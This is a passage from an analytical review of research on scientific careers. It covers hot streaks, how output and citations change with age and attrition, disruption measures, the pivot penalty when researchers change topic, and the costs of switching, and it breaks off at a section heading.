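The main challenge to constant odds comes from the order of a scientist's successes. *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2017; published in *Nature* in 2018) studied 3,480 artists, 6,233 film directors and 20,040 scientists. Each of a scientist's three most cited papers was equally likely to appear anywhere in the career, as the constant-odds rule predicts, but the three tended to come close together. The top two were 1.57 times as likely to be back to back as they would be if the scientist's papers were put in random order.

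To explain this, Liu and colleagues modeled each career as having a normal level of performance and a higher level that applies for one limited period. About 90% of scientists had at least one such hot streak, and most of those had exactly one. A streak typically lasted 3.7 years and was equally likely to begin at any point in a scientist's sequence of papers. Because the best papers usually fall within a streak, their timing looks random too. Scientists published no more papers than usual during a streak, and the impact of their papers returned to about its earlier level afterward.

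Scientists' streaks don't look like the gains that factory workers make through practice. A worker who has learned to fit a part faster is normally still faster the next year, while a scientist's streak ends. If streaks came from accumulated experience, one would also expect them to start later than chance predicts, but Liu and colleagues found that they did not.

Higashide, Miura and colleagues (2024), in *Mid-career pitfall of consecutive success in science*, studied more than 100,000 scientists and argued that the 3.7-year streak length may be an artifact. Liu and colleagues had smoothed each career over a window of at least five papers, which could make a single success look like a streak. Higashide and colleagues looked for runs in which at least three of five consecutive papers were among the scientist's own top 10%. Single successes were spread evenly over careers, but these runs were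 more common near the beginning and the end. About 65% of the runs involved repeated work with the same co-authors, and about 40% came from teams of ten or more.

Steady learning would not produce this U shape, because scientists have the least experience at the start of their careers. Early runs often came from close work with a few people, such as a mentor, and late ones from large projects. A scientist's collaborators may therefore explain many of the runs better than experience does.

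Liu, Dehmamy and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the onset of hot streaks across artistic, cultural, and scientific careers*, found a pattern that could be learning of a narrower kind. They measured how widely scientists spread their papers over topics with a score from 0 to 1, called entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ / log n

where pᵢ is the share of papers on topic i and n is the number of papers. Ten papers on a single topic score 0, ten on ten different topics score 1, and two on each of five topics score 0.70. Before a hot streak, scientists tended to spread their work more widely than usual, and during it they concentrated. The chemist John Fenn, for example, went from a score of 0.55 to 0.25 when he focused on electrospray ionization, a technique for analysing large molecules that won him a Nobel Prize in 2002.

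A scientist's streak was 19.2% more likely than the baseline to begin at a switch from exploring to concentrating. This is a relative increase, so a baseline chance of 10% would rise to about 12%. The chance was below the baseline when scientists explored without concentrating afterwards, or concentrated without exploring first.

One interpretation is that scientists try several topics, learn which is most promising and then pursue it. The topic they settled on was less likely than the others they had explored to be the most recent, most cited or most popular, which suggests that they weighed the options and did not just follow their latest success. This would be a plausible kind of learning by doing. But they probably learned only which topic was worth pursuing, and that knowledge loses most of its value once the topic is exhausted. A lasting gain in ability would have kept their later papers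 above the old level.

Success may also cause the concentration, since a scientist who has just had a hit has good reason to stay with the topic and finds it easier to get money and students for it. Scientists also worked in smaller teams than usual before a streak and in larger ones during it. Liu and colleagues controlled for career stage and impact and found that none of the other explanations they tried could account for streaks on its own, but they did not run an experiment. The 2021 results are reasonable evidence that exploration is useful before a scientist commits to a topic, but weak evidence that it makes anyone a better scientist.

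### What a misdirected attempt leaves behind

If the constant-odds rule is right, early work on a problem is worth doing mainly because each project is another attempt. Suppose a researcher has a 5% chance of a major success with each well-aimed paper and writes eight of them. The chance of at least one success is about 34%. If the researcher had written two misdirected papers first, the chance would still be 34%, because writing them would not have improved the odds on later papers, and the time spent on them would be lost. If those two papers had instead raised the odds on each later paper to 5.5%, the chance would be about 36%.

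According to Kellogg Insight's *Why a Scientist's Big Break May Be Just Around the Corner*, Dashun Wang, one of Sinatra's co-authors, sometimes calls the 2016 study "the hope project" because a scientist's best paper could still be the next one. The same result is a weaker argument for starting early. A newcomer who waits until the right problem is clear would have the same odds of success with each paper as someone of equal ability who spent years on the wrong problem. The veteran may have learned to write papers faster, and would then get more attempts per year.

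The 2021 results on hot streaks are consistent with one other benefit of practice. A researcher who tries several topics may find the one worth concentrating on. A failed project can help by ruling out its topic, but only if the researcher can tell that the topic is a poor one, which is hard when the topic is popular.

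## How much of a scientist's career growth is due to experience

Scientists usually publish more papers a year in mid-career than at the start. On the practice view, much of this growth comes from skill gained through experience, whereas Simonton argues that scientists make more attempts but that each attempt is no better than before. Part of the growth may also come from larger groups, the general rise in publication rates or less productive scientists leaving research.

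### Output by age

*The effects of aging of scientists on their publication and citation patterns* (Gingras, Larivière and colleagues, 2008) counted the papers that about 13,600 university professors in Quebec published between 2000 and 2007. Average output rose steeply between the ages of 28 and 40 and more slowly between 41 and 50. After 50, professors who were still publishing stayed at roughly three papers a year, but the average for all professors slowly fell because a growing share had retired or stopped doing research.

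Citations per paper, adjusted for field, fell from age 28 until the early fifties and then rose until 70. The number of papers that active professors had among the 10% most cited rose steadily until 70. Gingras and colleagues concluded that professors in middle age still write strong papers but also write many weaker ones, which lower their average.

The study compared people of different ages at the same time and did not follow anyone through a career, so the rise with age does not directly measure four decades of individual growth. A 60-year-old in the sample had probably started work in the 1970s, when universities put less pressure on academics to publish. That would make the rise look smaller than it is for any one person. Selective attrition, in which less productive academics leave, would make it look bigger.

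### The shapes of individual careers

Few scientists follow the average curve closely. Sunahara, Perc and Ribeiro (2023), in *Universal productivity patterns in research careers*, tracked 8,493 Brazilian researchers in 56 disciplines from their doctorates onward. They corrected for the general rise in publication rates (about 0.8 papers per year per decade in their data), compared each year's output with the researcher's own average, and used software to group careers of similar shape.

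About 39% of the careers rose to a single peak and then declined, and 35% were still rising. The rest declined early (8%), stayed roughly flat (6%), dipped and recovered (6%) or went up and down (6%). The peak usually came around mid-career, not in the early years as older studies had suggested.

Many of the rising careers were probably still at an early stage. Among researchers with 10 to 14 years of experience, 45% were on a rising path and 27% had passed a peak. Among those with more than 24 years, the figures were 19% and 65%. An experience curve flattens but never turns down, so experience alone cannot explain why most long careers had passed a peak. Something else, such as administrative work, waning interest or loss of funding, must eventually outweigh what these researchers had learned.

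All the Brazilian researchers held a fellowship for productive scientists, so people whose careers stalled early are mostly missing. The software's grouping of careers is also approximate. Two experts who sorted a quarter of the careers by eye agreed with the software 73% of the time.

Sunahara and colleagues also describe a 2017 study in which Way and colleagues fitted two straight lines to each of the careers of more than 2,000 computer science professors in the United States and Canada. Only about 20% of the careers had a quick early rise followed by a slow decline. Almost half rose throughout, fell throughout or stayed level. If practice were the main influence on output, equally experienced people should have more similar careers.

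### How departures hide a decline

*Publish or Perish* (Yu, Marschke and colleagues, 2023) has the best evidence on selective attrition, drawn from 5.6 million biomedical papers published between 1980 and 2009. In biomedicine the first author is usually a junior scientist who did most of the work, and the last author is usually the head of the laboratory, which let the researchers look at experience separately in each role.

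The researchers first subtracted the average citation count for a paper's year and subfield from the paper's own count. They then compared papers by authors with different amounts of experience in two ways. A simple comparison pooled everyone, while a stricter one used fixed effects to compare an author's papers only with other papers by the same person in the same role. A weak scientist who quits after five years can lower the average for early-career papers in the simple comparison, but not in the stricter one.

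The table gives the results for last authors. Each figure is the number of extra citations per paper, relative to papers whose last author had 31 to 40 years of experience. The average paper in the study had 29.5 citations.

| Last author's years of experience | Everyone pooled | Same author over time |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 1.5 | 14.1 |
| 6–10 | 2.7 | 9.8 |
| 11–15 | 3.7 | 6.7 |
| 16–20 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
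| 21–25 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 26–30 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| 31–40 | 0 | 0 |

In the pooled column, quality rises for about a decade and then falls a little, which is what an economist would expect if people first gain skill and later let it decline. The rise disappears when each author is compared only with themselves. First authors had a similar pattern, and their first papers received 19 more citations than papers by the most experienced first authors. In 95% of 289 biomedical subfields, first authors' citations were highest at the very start, and in 88%, last authors' citations were highest in the first five years.

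The two columns differ because the group changes as some scientists stop publishing. The typical last author still publishing at the end of a career had about 11 more citations per paper, across their whole record, than the typical last author in the first five years. This difference offsets most of the 14-citation decline within individuals, so the pooled curve is nearly flat. Clancy's figures for biomedical scientists, 50% to 65%, are almost identical to those of Yu and colleagues and probably come from the same research, so they are not separate evidence.

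The stricter method removes stable differences between people but not luck. Suppose 100 scientists with the same, unchanging ability each publish a first paper, and by chance half the papers get 40 citations and half get 20. If only the lucky half stay in science, and their later papers average 30, they will seem to have declined from 40 to 30. This effect could explain some of the early fall that Yu and colleagues found. It is unlikely to explain all of it, because nearly half of the fall for last authors comes after their first decade, when most departures have already happened.

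Experience is also hard to separate from calendar time. Subtracting each year's average may remove some of the effect of experience too, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge, though they got comparable results using a simple time trend instead.

Citations per paper can fall without a fall in skill. Yu and colleagues describe a model in which a senior scientist divides a fixed amount of effort among several students' papers, and so contributes less to each as the group grows, even if the scientist has become more skilled. Senior scientists also work with students of mixed ability, whereas as students they worked with a mentor who had already survived the selection. Yu and colleagues tested this explanation by comparing papers with equally good first authors and accounting for how many papers each scientist co-wrote, and the decline barely changed.

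Changes in reading habits do not seem to explain the decline in citations either. Authors at the start of their careers used more of the new terms that later became important, and the youngest first authors cited work about 14 months more recent than the oldest did. But when Yu and colleagues adjusted for such differences, most of the decline remained.

The number of papers fit the practice view more closely. Output per scientist peaked after 21 to 25 years of experience, whether or not Yu and colleagues adjusted for attrition. Individual scientists' output therefore does grow, although a scientist with more students would publish more papers without having learned anything.

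### How far early output predicts later output

If people learned a great deal from experience, and some learned faster than others, many slow starters should catch up. In *Quantifying Lifetime Productivity Changes*, Kwiek and Szymula looked for slow starters who had done so. Their sample was 320,564 scientists in 38 wealthy countries who had published for at least 25 years and were still active in 2023. They weighted each paper by the standing of its journal and ranked every scientist against others in the same discipline at three career stages.

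Of the 32,063 scientists in the top tenth for output in mid-career (publishing years 15 to 24), 52% had already been in the top tenth early in their careers (years 5 to 14), compared with the 10% expected by chance. Another 31% had been in the next two tenths, and only 162 scientists (0.5%) had been in the bottom tenth. The pattern was almost the same in late career, when 54% of the top tenth had also been in the top tenth in mid-career and 1.4% had been in the bottom tenth.

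If output at the two stages followed a joint bell curve, the 52% would correspond to a correlation of about 0.76. As a rough estimate, early output would then account for a little under 60% of the variation in scientists' mid-career output. Differences in how much people learned would be part of the other 40% or so, along with luck, illness, job changes and the size of a scientist's group.

If every scientist doubled their output through practice, their ranks would stay the same, so ranks can't be used to measure learning that everyone shares. The study is therefore evidence against the idea that experience lets weak starters overtake strong ones, but it is compatible with scientists improving in general. It also leaves out everyone who quit, and since slow starters quit more often, their chance of reaching the top is probably even lower than the figures suggest.

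Kwiek and Szymula's results would fit equally well with a fixed difference in ability, like the Q factor of Sinatra and colleagues, or with an early advantage that grows over time. A strong start attracts students and money, which lead to more papers. Tay (2026), in *Huge career analysis finds keys to productivity*, reports that in every field, scientists with larger teams had better odds of being in the top tenth.

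### Less disruption, more recombination

Citations and paper counts may miss changes in the kind of work that scientists do. *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age* (Steimer, 2026) describes a study that Haochuan Cui and three colleagues published in *Science* in May 2026. They followed 12.5 million scientists who published between 1960 and 2020, and measured two kinds of originality. A novel paper draws on areas of research that scientists had not previously connected. A disruptive paper displaces the work it builds on, so later authors cite it instead of its sources.

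The measure of disruption is

D = (Nᵢ − Nⱼ) / (Nᵢ + Nⱼ + Nₖ)

where Nᵢ is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, Nⱼ the number that cite both, and Nₖ the number that cite only the references. A paper that completely replaces its sources scores 1, and one that later authors always cite together with its sources scores −1.

Papers became more novel but less disruptive as the years since a scientist's first paper increased. Among 64,385 scientists with careers of at least 40 years, the chance of producing a paper in the most disruptive 10% declined sharply with experience in every field. Weaker researchers leaving research cannot explain this decline, because all of these scientists stayed.

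The average age of the papers scientists cited also rose, by about a month for every year of their careers. *Aging Scientists and Slowed Advance*, an earlier analysis of a different sample by Cui, Wu and Evans, found a rise from 8 years to 12 over a 40-year career. According to Pittwire, the University of Pittsburgh's news site, the paper a scientist cites most often typically came out two years before their own first publication.

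Of these results, the rise in novelty comes closest to showing a benefit of experience. People who have read and worked for longer know about more things they could combine. Lingfei Wu, a co-author of the *Science* paper, told Pittwire that older scientists are "just creative differently". The same knowledge may also make it harder for them to drop old ideas.

The evidence on disruption has serious problems. Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, point out that a paper with only three relevant later citations can score 0.33 if two of the citing papers do not cite its references. They reanalysed the *Science* paper's own data and found that the most disruptive countries were Iraq and Nigeria, where more than 55% of papers had a positive score, compared with 27% in China. Iraqi science probably does not overturn established ideas twice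 as often as Chinese science, and scientists in the three countries had nearly the same average experience.

Citation habits could account for much of the decline in disruption scores as scientists age. Scientists who cite famous older papers tend to score low, whatever their new work contributes, because later authors cite those papers too. Since scientists cite older work as they age, their scores could fall even if their ideas stayed as original. The *Science* paper checked its results against the text of papers and against reviews, which reduces this concern somewhat. *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science* (2025) found that several other citation measures also decline with experience, though less than the disruption measures, and all of them depend on how people cite.

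The same *Science* paper looked for a cause by studying the end of mandatory retirement for American professors in 1994. American scientists began to cite older work after the change, compared with British scientists. Larrègue and Gingras reply that the difference was statistically significant in only two years and amounted to about 0.3 years. This is too little to conclude much about ageing scientists.

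The decline in disruption also varies with how scientists spend their careers. *The Longevity of Innovation* (Lin, Risha and colleagues, 2026) measured how quickly researchers moved into new fields by fitting F ∝ N^β, where F is the number of fields a scientist has worked in and N is their number of papers. Herbert Simon, who worked in psychology, economics and computer science, had a β of 0.72, so his number of fields grew by about 65% each time his number of papers doubled. A physicist who stayed in one area had a β of 0.23, which corresponds to about 17% per doubling.

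Disruption fell with experience in every group that Lin and colleagues examined, but scientists in the top quarter for β were about as disruptive late in their careers as those in the bottom quarter were at the start. The top quarter also published fewer papers. These results are correlational, and two members of the team had worked on the *Science* study, which used the same index. The results suggest that the decline comes partly from long experience of one subject, although scientists who change subject face the pivot penalty, a fall in the impact of their new work.

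### How this fits with random timing

A steady decline in disruption is consistent with the random timing of scientists' most cited papers because the two results concern different papers. *Breaking down the relationship between academic impact and scientific disruption* (2023) examined the careers of 34,527 physicists and 27,598 computer scientists and found that their most cited papers tended to be less disruptive than the rest, although the few most disruptive papers in a career did attract a good share of citations. Scientists can therefore become less disruptive without losing their chance of a highly cited paper, especially if they get better at combining existing ideas.

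Average citations can also fall while the odds of writing a hit stay constant if, as Clancy suggested, weaker papers pull the average down. For example, suppose a scientist writes 10 papers early on, one with 100 citations and nine with 30 each. Later the scientist writes 20 papers, two with 100 citations each and 18 with 12 each. The average falls from 37 to about 21, but one paper in ten is a hit in both periods.

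Yu and colleagues' data do not fit this example perfectly, because the quality of a scientist's best work changed little over the career even as the number of papers rose. With constant odds, writing more papers in a given period should improve the best of them. The odds per paper therefore probably fall somewhat in biomedicine, though much less than average citations do. Neither constant nor falling odds leave room for a large improvement through practice.

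### Doctors who trained at the NIH

All these studies observe scientists who chose their own careers. An ideal experiment on whether research experience changes people would give it to some and withhold it from similar others. *Long-Term Effects from Early Exposure to Research* (Azoulay, Greenblatt and Heggeness, 2019) came fairly close to this using a programme from the Vietnam War.

Young American doctors facing the draft could meet their obligation by spending a few years doing research at the NIH, and competition for places was intense. The study covers 3,075 medical graduates who applied between 1965 and 1975. It compares those who attended with applicants who passed the first round of selection but did not get a place, after matching the groups on observable characteristics.

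Those who attended were twice as likely to go into research. Over their careers they gained publications, citations and grants at a much higher rate than the comparison group, and they trained more people who became successful researchers. The experience also had a lasting effect on the kind of research they did, which Azoulay and colleagues describe as "translational" in style because it connects laboratory science with the treatment of patients. This is some evidence that people can acquire at least a general sort of research taste by working alongside good scientists for a few years.

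It is less clear that the programme made anyone a more skilled researcher, because it could raise the group's output just by leading more doctors into research. If 40 of 100 trainees and 20 of 100 comparison doctors became researchers, and each researcher published 50 papers, the trainees would have 2,000 papers and the comparison doctors 1,000, with no difference in skill.

Besides practice, the programme gave trainees contacts, prestige and well-equipped laboratories. Selection was not random, and interviewers may have picked people for qualities that do not appear in the records, such as curiosity or determination, which would also raise later output. Azoulay and colleagues' result is therefore best taken as an upper estimate of the effect of early practice. It is stronger evidence about who enters research than about how good they become.

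Comparing applicants who scored just above and just below a funding cutoff would be cleaner, because they are nearly alike. However, a grant or fellowship brings money and reputation as well as time to practise, so a later gap in output could come from the funding rather than from the extra practice.

Testing skill directly would remove the effects of reputation, group size and luck with citations. Researchers could have doctoral students write a research proposal at the start and end of a year, and ask judges who do not know the dates to score each one against a fixed list of criteria. The study would still need a comparison group that did less research, since students also learn from courses and become more familiar with the task. It would also measure taste poorly, because a judge can see whether an experiment would test its hypothesis but not whether the answer will matter in ten years.

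### What is left for experience

Experience could explain the most growth in the first 10 to 15 years of a career. Quebec professors' output rose steeply until about age 40, and biomedical scientists' output kept rising, more slowly, into their third decade of publishing. Some of that growth comes from larger groups and more co-authors. The rest may come from learning to work faster, but no study here separates the two well enough to reliably estimate how much comes from learning.

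The quality of a scientist's individual papers improves very little after they begin publishing, so there is little growth for experience to explain. Average citations fall from the start, the best papers stay about as good, and only the ability to combine ideas from different areas seems to increase. Researchers could still be learning if rising demands on their time cancel out the gains, but any gains are too small to show in their papers.

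Most of a scientist's training happens before the first paper and in the first few years after it, the period that publication records cover worst. A beginner may learn a good deal from a year on a project that fails, but a scientist with 20 years of experience would probably gain much less skill from a similar year.

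## Whether research skill carries over to a new topic

A beginner who spends a year on a failed project gains something lasting only if the skills learned are useful on the next project. The clearest theory of this kind of transfer comes from economics and is about workers who change technology.

### A model of switching

Jovanovic and Nyarko (1996), in *Learning by Doing and the Choice of Technology*, modelled a single worker who learns a technology by using it. Each technology has a best setting that the worker doesn't know, and every use gives a noisy hint of what it is. Output is higher when the worker's guess is closer. If x is the worker's uncertainty about the setting (as a variance) and s is the variance of the noise, expected output is

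γⁿ(1 − x − s)

where n is the grade of the technology and γ, a number above 1, is the factor by which output potential rises with each grade. One use reduces x to sx/(s + x). Output on any one technology therefore approaches a ceiling, and a worker who wants to keep improving eventually has to switch. Moving up one grade changes the uncertainty from x to

αx + v

where α, between 0 and 1, sets how closely the new best setting follows the old one, and v is new uncertainty that no amount of experience with the old technology can remove. A leap of several grades repeats this step several times, so a bigger leap costs more expertise.

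Suppose that s is 0.1, α is 0.5, v is 0.25 and the new method is potentially 20% better than the old one. A beginner has an uncertainty of 0.5 about either method. A veteran who has used the old method ten times has an uncertainty of only about 0.01 about it. Their expected outputs over the next three attempts are:

| Attempt | Veteran who keeps the old method | Veteran who switches | Beginner on the new method |
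|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.48 |
| Second | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Third | 0.89 | 1.03 | 1.03 |

The veteran who switches to a method that is 20% better does worse at first and is still slightly behind in total after two attempts, so someone who needs results that soon would be right to refuse it. The beginner has no old skill to lose and should take up the new method immediately. Jovanovic and Nyarko conclude more generally that the prospect of a temporary drop can stop a skilled worker from ever moving to better technologies.

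Whether the veteran's skill transferred depends on the comparison, because on the first attempt after switching, the veteran produces 0.12 less than by staying but 0.29 more than the beginner. That lead almost disappears by the second attempt, since in this example the beginner learns so much from using the new method once. If the feedback from each attempt were three times as noisy, the veteran's lead on the second attempt would be about four times as large. Researchers get slow and unreliable feedback on much of their work, so a head start may last longer in research than in a factory.

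### Generations of memory chips

In *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, Irwin and Klenow (1994) measured transfer between products using quarterly shipments from 32 firms between 1974 and 1992. The shipments covered seven generations of dynamic random access memory (DRAM), a standard computer memory, and each generation stored four times as much per chip as the last. As much as 90% of a firm's output can be defective early in a generation, but this can fall below 10% as the firm gains experience. Within a generation, the learning rate was about 20%, close to Wright's figure for airframes.

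Many people in the semiconductor industry believed that a firm's experience making one generation of memory chips gave it a head start on the next. Irwin and Klenow tested this by estimating what fraction of a current chip each previous-generation chip counted as in a firm's total experience. The fraction was about 0.36 for the move from 4K to 16K chips and 0.13 for the move from 256K to 1M. For the other five transitions, it was too small to matter or too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Seven firms entered the market at the 64K generation without having made the earlier chips, and five firms that had made them left.

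Transfer was limited, even though each generation was a bigger version of the last, because much of the learning consisted of finding the faults in one particular production process, and the next process had different faults. Irwin and Klenow had no direct data on costs and inferred them from prices and market shares. Gruber (1998), in *Learning by Doing and Spillovers*, studied another kind of memory chip, the EPROM, and reached the opposite conclusion, calling learning across generations "pervasive". Benkard's aircraft data fell between the two, with partial transfer from one version of the TriStar to the next. The amount of transfer seems to vary a lot even between similar products, so we can't tell from the factory evidence how much to expect in research.

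### How researchers do when they change topic

The largest study of this in research is *Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology* by Hill, Yin and colleagues (2024), which *Nature* published in 2025 as *The pivot penalty in research*. A pivot is a move to a topic away from a researcher's earlier work. Hill and colleagues measured its size from the journals that a paper cites. For each new paper, they counted how often its reference list included each journal, and did the same for everything the author had written in the previous three years. If R_new and R_old are the two lists of counts, the size of the pivot is

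Φ = 1 − (R_new · R_old) / (‖R_new‖ ‖R_old‖)

The pivot is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two lists, one of how often the new paper cites each journal and one of how often the researcher's earlier papers did. It is 0 when both lists have the same journals in the same proportions, and 1 when the new paper cites none of the old journals. For example, if a geneticist has only ever cited one genetics journal and now writes a paper that splits its references evenly between that journal and an ecology journal, the pivot is 0.29.

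The main analysis covered 25.8 million papers published between 1970 and 2015, according to Nature Asia (2025). At the usual 5% threshold, the hit rate fell steadily from 7.4% for papers with the smallest pivots to 2.2% for those with the largest. Hill and colleagues call this fall the pivot penalty.

If weaker researchers change topic more often, high-pivot papers will do badly even if changing topic is harmless. Hill and colleagues therefore also compared each researcher's papers with other papers by the same person. The smallest pivots were 2.1 percentage points more likely to be hits than the researcher's other work, and the largest were 1.8 points less likely. The gap within one person's work is thus about 3.9 points, compared with 5.2 points in the raw data, so differences between researchers account for about a quarter of the raw gap.

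The penalty appeared in 93% of 154 scientific fields. It has become steeper over the past five decades, which fits the growing specialisation of researchers as knowledge accumulates. Patents had a similar pattern, with hit rates of 8.0% for the smallest pivots and 3.8% for the largest. Hill and colleagues also found that high-pivot papers were even scarcer among the top 1% and top 0.1% by citations than among the top 5%, so outsiders' higher failure rate did not come with a better chance of a spectacular discovery.

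### Lost knowledge or lost reputation

The penalty could arise because readers ignore an unfamiliar name, even if the researcher has lost no skill. To test this, Hill and colleagues compared papers that the same person had published in the same journal at around the same time. In this comparison, the relationship between pivot size and impact was about 28% less steep, so part of the penalty may reflect the researcher's reputation with a particular audience, but most of it remained.

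Outcomes that depend less on academic reputation declined too. Patents were 43% less likely to cite the highest-pivot papers than the lowest-pivot ones. The stock market valued companies' high-pivot patents about 29% less. Investors probably don't know or care what an inventor used to work on, so lower-quality work explains this fall better than the inventor's standing does.

High-pivot papers were more likely than others to combine sources that researchers rarely cite together, but they also drew less on the standard combinations in their new field. Earlier research had found that high-impact papers usually rest on a conventional base with a few unusual additions. Researchers who move to a new field seem to cite the unusual combinations without the conventional base, which suggests that much of what they lose is knowledge of an established literature. They could presumably learn this in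 time.

The penalty was only slightly smaller for researchers who moved early in their careers. Young researchers have less reputation to lose, so this is another reason to think that lost reputation explains only a small part of the penalty.

### When earlier work turns out to be wrong

Researchers choose when to change topic, and their reasons could affect the results. Some leave because they have run out of ideas, so their next papers might have been weak on any topic. To study unplanned moves, Hill and colleagues used retractions, in which a journal withdraws a paper because its results are unreliable. Retractions are the closest event in the data to discovering that one's work was misdirected, because researchers who built on a withdrawn paper learn that part of their own work may have been pointless.

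The published version covers 164,988 researchers who had cited someone else's paper before it was retracted. Hill and colleagues compared them with researchers who published at similar rates and had cited other papers from the same journal and year, tracking both groups from four years before the retraction to four years after. The affected researchers' hit rate fell by 0.4 percentage points relative to the others. It fell by 0.7 points among those who had cited the retracted paper more than once, and so had probably relied on it more. The average hit rate was 5%, so these are losses of roughly 8% and 14% of a researcher's hits.

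These researchers did not move far. In the 2024 draft, which had a slightly smaller sample, their average pivot rose by 0.025 on the scale from 0 to 1, and by 0.037 among those who had cited the retracted paper repeatedly. The median paper in 2020 on a subject other than COVID-19 had a pivot of 0.60. Most of these researchers had presumably lost one source among many and carried on with nearly the same work. The result is therefore the average effect of a small disturbance, not an estimate of what researchers lose by leaving a field. Someone who had to abandon a whole approach to AI safety would probably have to move much further.

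The fall in hit rate is also large for such a small move. If the 5.2-point raw gap were spread evenly over the scale, a pivot larger by 0.025 would lower the hit rate by about 0.13 points, a third of the observed fall. Forced moves may do more harm than chosen ones. But a retraction could also damage later work without any change of topic, if readers lose interest in the whole area or the researcher has to drop half-finished papers. Hill and colleagues used retractions as a natural experiment to estimate the effect of pivoting itself. This assumes that retractions affect later work only by making researchers change topic, which is doubtful, so the move itself probably accounts for only part of the fall.

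A smaller version of the analysis used a project published in 2015 that tried to reproduce 100 psychology studies and failed with 64. Researchers who had built on the failed studies also moved further from their earlier work afterwards and had fewer highly cited papers.

### Moving towards an important problem

The COVID-19 pandemic drew researchers to coronaviruses, which few had studied before 2020. By May of that year, 4.5% of new scientific papers were about COVID-19. The median pivot for these papers was 0.82. Because the papers were too recent to have many citations, Hill and colleagues scored each one by the usual hit rate of its journal.

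COVID-19 papers appeared in better journals than other papers with the same size of pivot, meaning the distance from the researchers' earlier work. This is unsurprising given the demand. But COVID-19 papers with larger pivots appeared in worse journals, which cancelled much of the advantage. The 45% with the largest pivots appeared, on average, in worse journals than ordinary papers with a median pivot or less. Many researchers tried to make up for missing expertise by finding collaborators. COVID-19 papers had about 1.5 more authors than was typical for their field, and their authors worked with new people unusually often. Larger teams and teams with new members did better, but their papers also appeared in worse journals when the pivot was larger.

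The pandemic is good evidence that work on an important problem attracts attention, and that researchers new to the problem are still at a disadvantage. It is weaker evidence about how long the disadvantage lasts, because the 2020 papers came from people who had worked on the subject for a few months at most.

### Whether the cost is temporary

The Unjournal, an organisation that commissions public reviews of research, published *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* in 2025. The reviewer praised the study's data and the breadth of its method, but objected that Hill and colleagues had not explored the benefits of pivoting enough. The reviewer also suggested that the timing of rewards or changes in what journals prefer could explain some of the results, and questioned the use of journals instead of fields to measure distance.

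Hill and colleagues found similar results when they counted citations over different periods and when they measured pivots by field instead of by journal. Changes in journals' preferences could still explain part of the growth in the pivot penalty over time, though probably not the penalty found when comparing papers in the same journal.

The objection about benefits is more serious, because the measure compares each paper only with the author's last three years of work. Suppose a researcher has written three papers with 30 references each, all to one journal, and then moves to a topic whose papers cite only a different journal. The first paper on the new topic has a pivot of 1. If the researcher stays there, the next three have pivots of about 0.68, 0.45 and 0.29, and once the old papers are more than three years old the pivot falls to 0. The measure then treats the new topic as familiar,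 and any success there counts in favour of small pivots. The penalty therefore describes how researchers fare when they first arrive at a topic. Hill and colleagues leave open whether a researcher whose first attempt fails should give up or keep building expertise in the new area.

Yu, Szymanski and Jia (2021), in *Become a better you*, looked at longer periods and found something close to the opposite. They compared the first eight and last eight papers of 14,726 physicists, using the subject codes that physics journals attach to papers. Scientists whose topics had changed more were more likely to see their citations rise, even after allowing for differences between fields. The correlation between the size of the change and the share of scientists whose citations rose was 0.78. This correlation uses averages for groups of scientists, so it greatly overstates how well one could predict the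 outcome for any one person. They found no relationship between the size of the change and how fast people published, once they allowed for the total number of papers.

The sample includes only physicists who published at least 16 papers, so it omits anyone who moved and then failed to publish, as Yu, Szymanski and Jia acknowledge. Chance could also produce some of the pattern. If physicists with unlucky early papers were more inclined to change topic, their citations would tend to rise afterwards wherever they went. The two studies don't necessarily conflict. The physicists seem to have made big changes of direction in small steps over their careers. A researcher can be set back by each step and still end up on a better topic, as the veteran does by the third attempt in the example based on Jovanovic and Nyarko's model.

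### The comparison that is missing

The pivot penalty compares a researcher working off topic with the same researcher, or others, working on topic. Measuring the value of transferable skill instead requires comparing an experienced researcher who is new to a topic with someone who is new to the topic and has never done research. In the example with two methods, the penalty corresponds to the difference between 0.89 and 0.77, and the value of experience corresponds to the difference between 0.77 and 0.48. The penalty can be large even when the value of experience is large too.

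Hill and colleagues' data can't show whether earlier experience helps a researcher who moves to a new topic. That would require a comparison with complete beginners, and a first-time author has no earlier reference list from which to measure a pivot. Researchers making the largest kind of pivot had a 2.2% chance of a hit. If a beginner on the same topic would have a 1% chance, earlier experience more than doubled the researcher's chance, despite the pivot penalty. If the beginner would also have a 2.2% chance, the experience didn't improve the quality of the work.

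Adding first-time authors to the data would not solve the problem either, because beginners usually write their first papers with a supervisor who knows the subject and often chose the question. Yu, Marschke and colleagues found that biomedical scientists' earliest papers as first authors were on average their most cited, which surely owes something to their mentors. A fair test would need to compare experienced outsiders with beginners, give both groups equal help from experts on the topic, and count the people who tried and published nothing.

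The pivot penalty can still help estimate how much worse it is to train on the wrong topic than on the right one. A researcher who spent five years on the right problem makes a small pivot to the next paper, while one who spent them on something unrelated makes a large one. The 3.9-point gap within researchers is a rough guide to the second researcher's disadvantage on first arriving at the problem. It doesn't show whether either researcher is better off than someone who waited and did no research.

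### What it takes to move a scientist

Research skill that carries over to a new topic is of little use if scientists won't switch topics. In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), the Harvard economist Kyle Myers studied how biomedical scientists responded when the NIH offered grants for particular topics. Myers concluded that switching costs are large, and that persuading a scientist to work on even marginally different topics takes a substantial amount of money. According to the abstract of an earlier draft, reproduced in the Marginal Revolution blog post *The elasticity of science* (2018), moving a scientist by one standard deviation, which Myers described as a qualitatively small difference, took four times the usual funds, or about $1 million more a year. The final paper's abstract doesn't repeat this figure, so it is best treated as an indication of scale.

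Scientists would probably want extra money to change topics even if all their skills transferred, because they may like their subject, have students halfway through a thesis on it, or expect reviewers to trust them less elsewhere. Myers also found that targeted grants may more than repay their extra cost, because more productive scientists pursued them. This is weak evidence that able researchers can do good work on a topic they did not choose, since it may only show that they were able to begin with.

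High switching costs fit the prediction that skilled workers may refuse a better technology. They also suggest that a researcher who discovers a project was misdirected may be tempted to look for a nearby problem still worth solving. Staying in the same area would preserve the most skill, but the nearby problem could be irrelevant too.

### People at the start of a research career

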